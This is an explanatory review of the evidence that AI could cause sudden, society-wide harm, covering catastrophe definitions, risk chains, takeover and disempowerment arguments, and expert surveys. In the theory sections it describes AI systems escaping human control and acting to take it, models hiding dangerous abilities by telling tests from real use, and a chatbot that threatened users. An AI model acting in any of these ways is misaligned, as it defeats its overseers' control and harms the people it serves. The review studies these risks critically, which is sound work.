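# How strong is the evidence that AI could cause rapid, society-wide harm?

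## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that normally take human thought, such as writing, programming or recognising what is in a picture. Most current worries concern general-purpose models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of data and can handle many kinds of task. The most capable of these at a given time are called frontier models. Many run only on computers that their developers control. Others are open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and run.

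Researchers, governments and the heads of AI companies have warned that AI systems could help someone start an epidemic, bring down power or water networks, put millions out of work, or escape human control altogether. Sceptics answer that most of this has never happened and that forecasts about it are guesswork. Both camps cite evidence, which comes from theoretical arguments, surveys of experts, calculations, experiments, official statistics and records of past incidents.

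*Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), offers three questions for judging a claim: what exactly is the claim, what was actually tested, and do the two match? Its example is GPQA, a respected science exam for AI models, whose scores people use to support inflated claims about machine reasoning. With claims about disaster, it is often unclear what exactly is being claimed.

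### Severity, reach and speed

A harm's severity is how bad it is, its reach is how many people or institutions it affects, and its speed is how quickly it grows compared with the time needed to respond. People often confuse the three. A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian causes severe harm with almost no reach. Automated scam calls can reach millions of people but only briefly annoy most of them. A software fault that spreads between hospitals in an afternoon moves faster than any regulator can respond, while the disappearance of a type of office job over fifteen years gives workers time to retrain, even if it affects more people.

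In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes AI risks along seven dimensions, including reach, and treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Separating them seems right because evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other, even though the end state might be the same.

### Where catastrophe begins

Most definitions of catastrophic harm combine severity and reach into a single count of deaths or dollars, but their thresholds differ widely.

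*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives one threshold for catastrophic harm. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The study asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. It defined catastrophic harm as more than 1 million deaths, more than US$100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The research group MIT FutureTech has published the full severity scale, which has five levels and covers ten kinds of harm. Experts were told to use the highest level that applied.

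The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses two other thresholds. LEAP is a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or US$100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. It also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years.

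California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on transparency for frontier developers, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than US$1 billion in property damage. Under the full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have taken more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

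Now invent an event. An AI system contributes to a disaster that kills 200 people and destroys US$2 billion worth of property.

| Definition | Deaths | Money | Other conditions | The invented event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million | More than US$100 billion | Or civilisation-scale intangible harm | No. It is "severe", one level down |
| LEAP, major harm event | At least 50 | US$100 billion | AI-driven, before the end of 2050 | Yes, on deaths alone |
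| LEAP, global catastrophe | More than 10% of people alive | No money threshold | Within a five-year period | No, by a factor of about four million |
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50, counting serious injuries | More than US$1 billion in property | Single incident, frontier model, one of three routes | Depends on how it happened |

Whether a disaster counts under SB 53 depends on details other than its size. A nerve agent attack by terrorists who had expert-level help from a frontier model would count, unless they could have found substantially the same information in public sources. A disaster caused by the same model making a mistake while running a chemical plant on its operator's instructions would not count, because it fits none of the three routes. A disaster caused by a smaller model would not count either, whatever the toll. Some financial losses are also excluded. The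 legislative analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage.

Dividing each money threshold by its death threshold gives US$100,000 per death on the Delphi scale, about US$20 million in SB 53 and US$2 billion for LEAP's smaller threshold. Presumably nobody chose these ratios on purpose. Saeri and colleagues warn in their footnotes that the anchors on their scale may not be equivalent (an authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million) and that small changes to the anchors could shift some results. The scale also has a gap between "severe" financial loss, which stops at US$10 billion, and "catastrophic" loss, which starts at US$100 billion.

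When the Delphi panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, some panellists may have pictured a million deaths and others a financial loss that one very destructive hurricane could cause. None of the four definitions compares the pace of the harm with the time anyone would need to stop it, although SB 53 specifies a single incident and LEAP a five-year window.

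### From a capable system to a harmed society

Six links connect an AI system to society-wide harm: capability, access, attempt, success, damage and spread. In hacking, for example, the system must be capable of exploiting a flaw in, say, the software that runs water pumps. Someone who would misuse the system must gain access to it despite the developer's safeguards, and then attempt an attack. The attack must succeed against real defences and do damage, such as stopping the pumps and making people ill. The harm must also spread, because a thousand other utilities run the same software or because hospitals cannot work without water. In an accident, the attempt is just an operator using the system where its mistakes matter. In the labour market, it is an employer's decision to replace staff.

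The probability that the whole chain holds is the product of the probabilities of its links, each conditional on the earlier links holding. If each of the six links has a 50% chance, the whole chain has a 1 in 64 chance. A laboratory test that proves the capability beyond doubt raises that to 1 in 32, which is still far from showing that the harm is likely. Repeated attempts also make success more likely. If an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working and is attempted independently 1,000 times, the probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A low success rate is therefore little reassurance when many people can use the tool.

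No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Tests of AI systems measure capability, and provide some evidence about access when testers try to get around the safeguards. Controlled trials measure how far volunteers get with a task, but they cannot show how many people would try, because the experimenter supplies the access and requests the attempt. Incident reports document individual attempts, successes and damage, but not how many cases went unnoticed. Population statistics on jobs or fraud measure damage and spread, but usually cannot isolate AI's share. Expert surveys collect opinions about every link rather than observations. A risk model combines numbers for each link, whether measured or guessed. Theory can show that a link is possible, which is most useful for spread, where there is least to observe.

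### Some statistical ideas

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without AI. The FBI reported nearly US$21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from US$10.3 billion in 2022, figures that the Forecasting Research Institute cites. AI may account for much or little of the rise, since we can't observe what the 2025 losses would have been without it. Experiments approximate the counterfactual by comparing people who are given AI with people who have only their existing tools. Researchers call the difference in performance *uplift*. SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information applies the same idea in law.

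A *base rate* is how often something has happened before in comparable circumstances. The space shuttle Challenger's base rate of disaster was zero over nine launches, before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists that record among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings. Nine flights were too few to rule out even a large risk, because a craft with a 28% chance of disaster per flight would still survive nine in a row about one time in twenty (0.72^9 ≈ 0.05).

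A *confidence interval* expresses that kind of limit as a range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. Suppose 15 of 100 volunteers complete a dangerous task with AI and 10 of 100 without it. The difference is 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about −4 to +14. The data are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate, even though a newspaper could report "no significant effect".

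*External validity* is how far a result holds outside the setting that produced it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That result doesn't show how well the agent would do against a bank whose staff are watching the network. The report describes a general "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Test scores often seem to overstate practical usefulness, but models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might stay hidden during testing.

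*Heavy-tailed* harm is harm in which a few very large events make up most of the total. If 99 accidents kill 10 people each and one kills 100,000, the average is about 1,010 deaths per accident. An average calculated before the large accident happened would be 10, about a hundred times too low, even with excellent data on the earlier accidents.

### Acting before the evidence is in

AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm from AI.

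The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others because the evidence is uneven. Bengio and colleagues describe it as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future capabilities, it consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Robust evidence that a harm exists may still leave its size unclear. They regard AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. Their review also covers only evidence published before December 2025, which is old for this field.

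People disagree about what to do in the meantime. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford computer scientist, and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024) that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. They warned that significant legislation without a clear understanding of its target could do more harm than good. The same dispute arose in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science.

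Casper and colleagues replied that the available evidence is a skewed sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published an account of what had gone wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure get less study, and harms without precedent leave no data. The industry also pays for much of the research, and they noted that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that it did not disclose. They also drew an unflattering comparison between the call for more evidence and older debates, setting remarks from the recent AI debate beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and inviting readers to guess which was which.

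The parallel with tobacco shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong in this case. By 1965 a large body of data already linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco industry was disputing it. No comparable body of data exists for an AI system escaping human control and killing a million people.

Casper and colleagues' better argument distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and they accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone it, though not always a decisive one. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, through requirements such as registering large models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They argue that thin evidence is a reason to adopt these rules, because the rules produce the missing information.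 They also address the objections that the paperwork is a burden and that it could lead to stricter law. They answer that leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding items, and that stricter law would follow only if the new information persuaded lawmakers.

Bommasani's side has moved in that direction, or perhaps was already close to it. In 2025 he and a larger group published a second article, in *Science*. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, the group wanted policy to speed up the production of evidence, so that governments are not paralysed by the lack of it. The group wants testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring after deployment and legal protection for outside researchers. Much of that is also on Casper and colleagues' list of fifteen measures.

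California ended up close to this common ground. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that Newsom convened after his veto, counts modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing as evidence, along with observed harm. SB 53 followed three months later and consists almost entirely of procedural requirements. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, and frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. People still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it bans a release or a use.

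## Theory: how AI harm could be sudden or spread through a whole society

No AI system has yet killed a million people or brought down a country's infrastructure, so the case for expecting such an event rests partly on argument. Three arguments recur. The first is that AI systems that help build their successors could escape human control. The second is that a model many institutions depend on could fail everywhere at once. The third is that people could hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose their influence over society. Each would affect a whole society, but at very different speeds, which would determine whether anyone could respond in time.

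### Doubling time and response time

Suppose the damage from an event doubles every d days, and the people who could stop it need L days to notice, decide and act. In that time, the damage multiplies by 2^(L/d). If the response takes two weeks (L = 14) and the damage doubles daily (d = 1), a loss of US$1 million grows by a factor of 2^14, or about 16,000, to about US$16 billion. If the damage doubles every 30 days, the same loss grows by a factor of only 2^(14/30), or about 1.4, to about US$1.4 million.

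When harm doubles quickly, a faster response can greatly limit it. Harm that doubles daily grows by a factor of about 16,000 in two weeks, but 128 in one week. Such harm could double 15 times before SB 53's ordinary 15-day deadline for reporting an incident, and once before its 24-hour deadline for emergencies.

Most processes that double within a day are digital. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Epidemics are slower. Deaths from COVID-19 doubled roughly every three days in several European countries in March 2020, which is a 25-fold rise in two weeks. AI grows more slowly still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips doubles every seven months.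 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the length of coding task AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. Neither figure measures damage. But the usual response to growing capabilities is legislation, and if a law takes two years, the length of task AI can complete would grow 64-fold in that time at a four-month doubling time.

The formula has limits. Exponential growth stops when there are no targets left, as it did with the Slammer worm, and some harms are at full scale from the start.

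### Systems that help to build their successors

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement. As an argument for catastrophe, it runs like this:

1. AI systems do much of the work of building more capable AI systems. *Tested: they do a growing share.*
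2. Each improvement speeds up the next, so that progress accelerates even without more staff or chips. *Roughly measured, not established.*
3. Developers let the process run without knowing how to keep the later systems under control. *Untested; it depends on their choices.*
4. The later systems become able to overcome human resistance, in the physical world as well as in software. *Untested.*
5. At least one of them acts to take control. *Tested only in artificial settings, on weaker systems.*

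If all five hold, people lose control, perhaps within months.

Even an ordinary user can now see AI doing some AI research. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking a commercial AI system, in a single prompt, to train a language model from scratch. The system did so without further help and tried out improvements when asked, though the resulting model was far weaker than the system that built it. This falls short of a self-sustaining process, in which AI would do most of the work for cycle after cycle with little human direction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats that possibility as uncertain.

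Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for acceleration that sustains itself. Call the efficiency of AI algorithms A: the higher it is, the less computing power a given level of ability takes. Improving A has two effects on the rate of further improvement. It changes how hard the next idea is to find, and it makes AI more capable, which speeds up the search. Progress accelerates by itself if

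a + b × c > 1

where a is the percentage change in the rate of improvement that comes directly from a 1% rise in A, b is the change that comes from a 1% rise in AI capability, and c is the percentage by which a 1% rise in A increases capability. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1, because good ideas become harder to find. If a were 0.4, the loop through AI, b × c, would have to exceed 0.6.

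Using data available in September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for the condition to hold, a one-point gain on a standard index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimated that the actual gain since coding agents arrived was 9% and rising. In November, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. This doesn't show that the condition holds, because the condition concerns what would happen if companies stopped adding chips and staff, and they are still adding both.

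An acceleration in AI progress could also end. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI reduces the computing power needed for one of them to almost nothing. The total falls by only about half, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Physical work also limits the pace. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that nobody can speed up the manufacture of better chips without limit.

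Conitzer uses a game between two players, such as companies, to show why developers might go ahead with the process even if they thought it dangerous. Starting the process brings a player a benefit of 1, but each start does expected damage of r to both players. If r is 3/4, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, yet both end up with −1/2 when they could have had 0. If r is 3/2, starting is a mistake even for a selfish player. But if such processes are either all safe or all ruinous, a second one adds no danger. Then, with r still at 3/2, a player does better to abstain if the other abstains and to start if the other starts. So whether the premise about developers holds depends partly on what they believe about their rivals.

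It is even less clear what self-improvement would produce. At a workshop in October 2026, Conitzer found that participants had different outcomes in mind without realising it. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly in the digital world, and others pictured AI running factories and robots. AI might also act for reasons people cannot grasp at all. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might become superb at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without becoming much better at other things. In that case, self-improvement could accelerate without producing a system that could overpower anyone.

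The claim that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would try to take control rests mainly on two ideas: high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and power is useful for most goals. Chin observes that people who argue this way seldom spell out the physical steps to catastrophe. They treat catastrophe as the default outcome once a superintelligence exists.

### Many institutions, one model

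A shared model could cause widespread harm without being especially intelligent, and without wanting anything.

1. Many important institutions rely on the same model, or on models that make the same mistakes. *Partly tested.*
2. Some event makes those models fail at the same time. *Tested with AI agents in markets.*
3. The institutions cannot switch to something else quickly enough. *Untested for general-purpose AI; ordinary software offers precedents.*
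4. Failing together does more damage than the same failures would do on different days. *Seen in other technologies.*

If 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance per day that their AI system fails, an average of one hospital a day has a failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more happen on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 hospitals run one model that fails everywhere at once, they all lose it on the same day three or four times a year. The average is the same in both cases, so a record of average failures would not distinguish them.

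Researchers call decision-makers' dependence on the same system "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the concern in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring system can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because decision-makers who share a system make the same errors.

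Using models from different companies may do little to prevent them from failing together. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies failed together more often than two weak models from the same company. When the agents faced deliberately misleading information, the market's tracking error (how far it strays from its benchmark) was five to seven times as large as with random noise alone. It is unknown whether the same happens in hospitals or power grids.

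Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against taking the comparison with agriculture too far. Although Raghavan helped to formalise the concern about monoculture in 2021, he and Hedden now doubt that it makes the same people more likely to be rejected everywhere. Their argument is about fairness in decisions such as hiring, and does not settle whether a shared fault could stop essential services.

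Ordinary software has already caused sudden, widespread harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but by then it had already reached those computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a more ambiguous case. Trading algorithms reacting to one large sell order helped to cut the value of American shares by almost US$1 trillion, though prices recovered within half an hour. Chin notes that the fall took minutes but the switch to automated trading had taken years, so slow adoption can create the conditions for a sudden failure.

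### Gradual disempowerment

The slowest argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It requires no sudden jump in capability and no AI plotting against anyone. Their six claims, in shortened form, are:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will. *Supported by history.*
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their labour and thought. *Plausible, but hard to test, because no society has run without human labour.*
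3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. *Untested at scale.*
4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI pursues those rewards more effectively. *Untested at scale.*
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when money buys political influence. *Familiar among humans, untested for AI.*
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may eventually be unable to meet their basic needs. *Untested.*

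A state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens whose work it no longer needs. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot afford land, energy or food. Relative disempowerment could look like prosperity for a long time. A fall in the share of American national income that goes to workers could be a warning sign. That share has stayed near 60% for over a century, so wholesale replacement of human labour should be visible in it.

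This problem can be harmful even if it grows slowly. If it doubled every five years and an effective response took twenty, it would grow 16-fold in that time. The response might take even longer as people lost the means to demand it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out political conflict, collective action and changes in public attitudes, all of which have redirected technologies before. There are already signs of such reactions. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, reports that safety concerns took over public debate in September 2026 after the Hugging Face security incident and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection, arguing that companies which profit from replacing people will use their growing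 wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The disagreement is about whether people would resist early enough, since strikes work only while employers still need workers.

Jedlička adds that the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause disruption, much as a rumour of insolvency can ruin a sound bank. This harm could happen much faster than gradual disempowerment.

### From hazard to harm

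Chin's account is broader than these three arguments. It describes six catastrophic risks, each as a chain from a hazard (a potential source of harm) to an event to a consequence, and gives a historical parallel for each.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Model with the relevant capabilities | Release of an agent | Mass injury and death | Anthrax letters, 2001 |
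| Cyberattack | Model with offensive capabilities | Attack | Damage to infrastructure or supply chains, international conflict | Stuxnet, 2010 |
| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | AI makes bioweapons and drones | Human extinction | Coup in Chile, 1973 |
| Gradual loss of control | AI with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Loss of human autonomy | Flash Crash, 2010 |
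| Environmental | Energy-hungry data centres | More use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Geopolitical | Unstable relations between states | Any trigger | War | Cold War proxy wars |

The chains help show where safeguards could go. For a biological attack, a developer could limit what its tools can do, or a government could prepare for the pandemic that might follow. But the parallels are loose. The anthrax letters killed five people, and Stuxnet, a computer worm, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Both outcomes were far less severe than the consequences in the table. The coup involved only humans. Chin took the pathway for sudden loss of control from a work of fiction, and assigned no probability or severity to any of the six pathways.

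*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) goes further and attaches dates. In its story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in the course of 2027. AI wipes out humanity in the "race" ending, while the "slowdown" ending is more hopeful. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented the story as one of many possible futures. A story with so many detailed steps is much less likely to come true than its individual steps.

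The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have since moved both later and earlier. When the scenario was published, its forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Their median dates, by which they thought AGI had an even chance of having arrived, were later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median at the time as 2028 and Eli Lifland's as 2031. By January 2026, these had moved to December 2030 and January 2035. The next month, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%.

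Then the forecast dates moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was METR's estimate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

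The forecasters deserve credit for publishing and scoring their predictions, but a forecast that shifts by years within months is a weak basis for planning around any particular year. The revisions also concern when a capability will arrive. They provide little evidence about whether people would then lose control, which was always the more speculative claim.

### Do institutions set the pace?

The best-known case against sudden transformation is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not mean trivial. They separate inventing new AI methods, developing products and deciding to adopt them, and argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. For example, a hospital cannot use a new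 model until it has been made into a product, and then the hospital must test it, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. They reject "fast takeoff", a sudden leap to superintelligence, and describe what they see as the median outcome without giving probabilities.

Their position has since become more conditional. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of social transformation. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical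 trials take years. They want to find out which of these delays can safely be shortened, and they want much more investment in society's ability to absorb shocks.

They also doubt that current measurements provide much evidence about self-improvement, since most use tasks whose results are easy to check. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Even some people at AI companies expect delays outside the laboratory. Conitzer quotes two Anthropic authors who think bottlenecks will still determine how quickly most people experience change.

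These arguments are persuasive about jobs, medicine and public services, where AI has an effect only after someone decides to use it. Gradual disempowerment and failures of a shared model also depend on prior adoption. But software agents can affect institutions that have not adopted them. A water company that has never bought an AI product can still be the target of an AI-run cyberattack, because the pumps and computers it installed years ago are vulnerable. Chin notes that such an attack could in theory proceed without any human involvement. Self-improvement does not require the wider economy to take part either. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the loop can run entirely inside AI companies, which adopt their own tools very quickly.

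The reply also has limits, because an agent still needs computing power, and perhaps money and accounts that a bank or cloud provider can cut off. Defenders can use AI as well, and anything that involves factories or laboratories takes time. Institutional delay therefore slows some harms much more than others, so a forecast of slow economic change is not evidence that cyberattacks will also be slow.

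None of these arguments yields a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the five premises about self-improving systems gives 3% if each has a 50% chance and 59% if each has a 90% chance, with no change to the argument. Theory can show that a mechanism is possible and what conditions it would need, such as a feedback loop above a certain strength or a shared model with no fallback. Estimating how likely those conditions are requires measurement or, where nobody can measure them yet, judgment.

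## Expert surveys and forecasts

Researchers often ask experts to estimate probabilities that nobody can measure. In recent surveys, the typical estimate for an AI catastrophe has ranged from less than 0.1% to 25%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions and in who answered them.

Five surveys give a good picture of the range of expert opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts, conducted in autumn 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. That survey is now dated, since its respondents had seen ChatGPT but nothing like today's AI agents. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. In the Delphi study by Saeri and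 colleagues, 272 experts rated only risks within their own expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety gave estimates before a summit on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The most recent survey is the ninth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. LEAP's experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

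| Survey | Outcome | Period | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | The one thing that worries people most about AI | None | None | 3% named existential risks |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over US$100 billion lost, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | September 2025 to September 2030 | No additional AI safeguards | Mean above 10% for 18 of 24 risks, highest 21.5% |
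| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | None | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| LEAP, major harm event | At least 50 deaths or US$100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | None | Median 62% |
| LEAP, global catastrophe | Over a tenth of people die within five years | By 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Median 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |

A few very high answers can pull a survey's mean far above its median (the middle answer), as they did in the 2023 survey. Comparing one survey's mean with another's median can therefore make the two surveys appear to disagree when they don't.

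### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts tested the effect of wording by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the extinction question. Respondents who were asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause extinction or severe disempowerment gave a median answer of 5%. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%. The median was 10% among respondents who were asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome.

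That last result is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version of the question, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But the means also differed (19.4% for loss of control against 16.2% for AI advances in general), by more than chance would easily produce. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine.

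Answers to questions about dates were even more sensitive to wording. When AI Impacts asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked the same about every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years between two nearly identical milestones.

A 2023 experiment with college graduates found an even larger effect. Some participants first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave odds for an AI catastrophe in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. So "5%" may just be how people express "unlikely, but not impossible". AI Impacts doubts this in its *FAQ*, because a researcher who meant one in a million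 would presumably enter 0% or 1%, and many of its respondents gave 10% or more.

Another problem is that the 2023 survey combined extinction with disempowerment. Newspapers reported the result as a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, but respondents could also have been thinking of a future in which people survive without power. AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the 5%. Some of the 59 safety leaders distinguished between the two outcomes. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not even be bad.

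The University College London survey asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and did not ask for probabilities. Existential risks were named by 3% of respondents. This result is compatible with the older 5% figure, though it is often cited against it, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well worry most about misinformation, which 86% of the 2023 respondents considered a substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan and colleagues have good evidence that existential risk is not most researchers' main worry, but their result does not show that the other 97% consider the risk negligible.

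### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey never specified how AI would cause extinction.

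Critics are partly right that the AI Impacts survey assumed high-level machine intelligence would exist. It told respondents to assume this when it asked about the long-run effects of AI in general, and the median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes was 5%. But the three questions about extinction did not include this assumption, and their medians were 5% or 10%, so removing it would probably not have changed the headline result.

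Most of AI Impacts' reply addresses a different criticism, that worried people were more likely to take part. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the later questions. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else.

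People who had barely considered the subject gave the same number as those who had. This is a strong answer to the claim that activists produced the result, but it also strengthens Dietterich's other complaint. The survey is good evidence that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, but poor evidence that the chance is near 5%. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends it mainly as evidence of that concern. Many people used to assume that nobody working in AI was worried, and the survey showed that they were wrong. AI Impacts itself describes the forecasts as rough estimates that call for more dedicated analysis.

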